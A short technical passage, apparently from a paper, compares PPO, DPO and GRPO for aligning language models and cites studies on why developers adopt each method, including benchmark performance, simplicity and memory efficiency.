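In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, while DPO often produced the best results on academic benchmarks. DPO had become popular with developers of open models such as Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2. Ivison and colleagues attributed this to DPO being easy to implement and use, but they recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best performance.

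In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues called DPO and GRPO the "gold standard" for aligning language models. They attribute GRPO's spread to its success in training models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, and DPO's popularity to its simple offline training. Online DPO also saves memory because it needs only two responses per prompt in each training step. The semi-online version can generate many responses in parallel while training continues, which helps more as models get larger. None of these reasons for using the methods depends on a convergence theorem.
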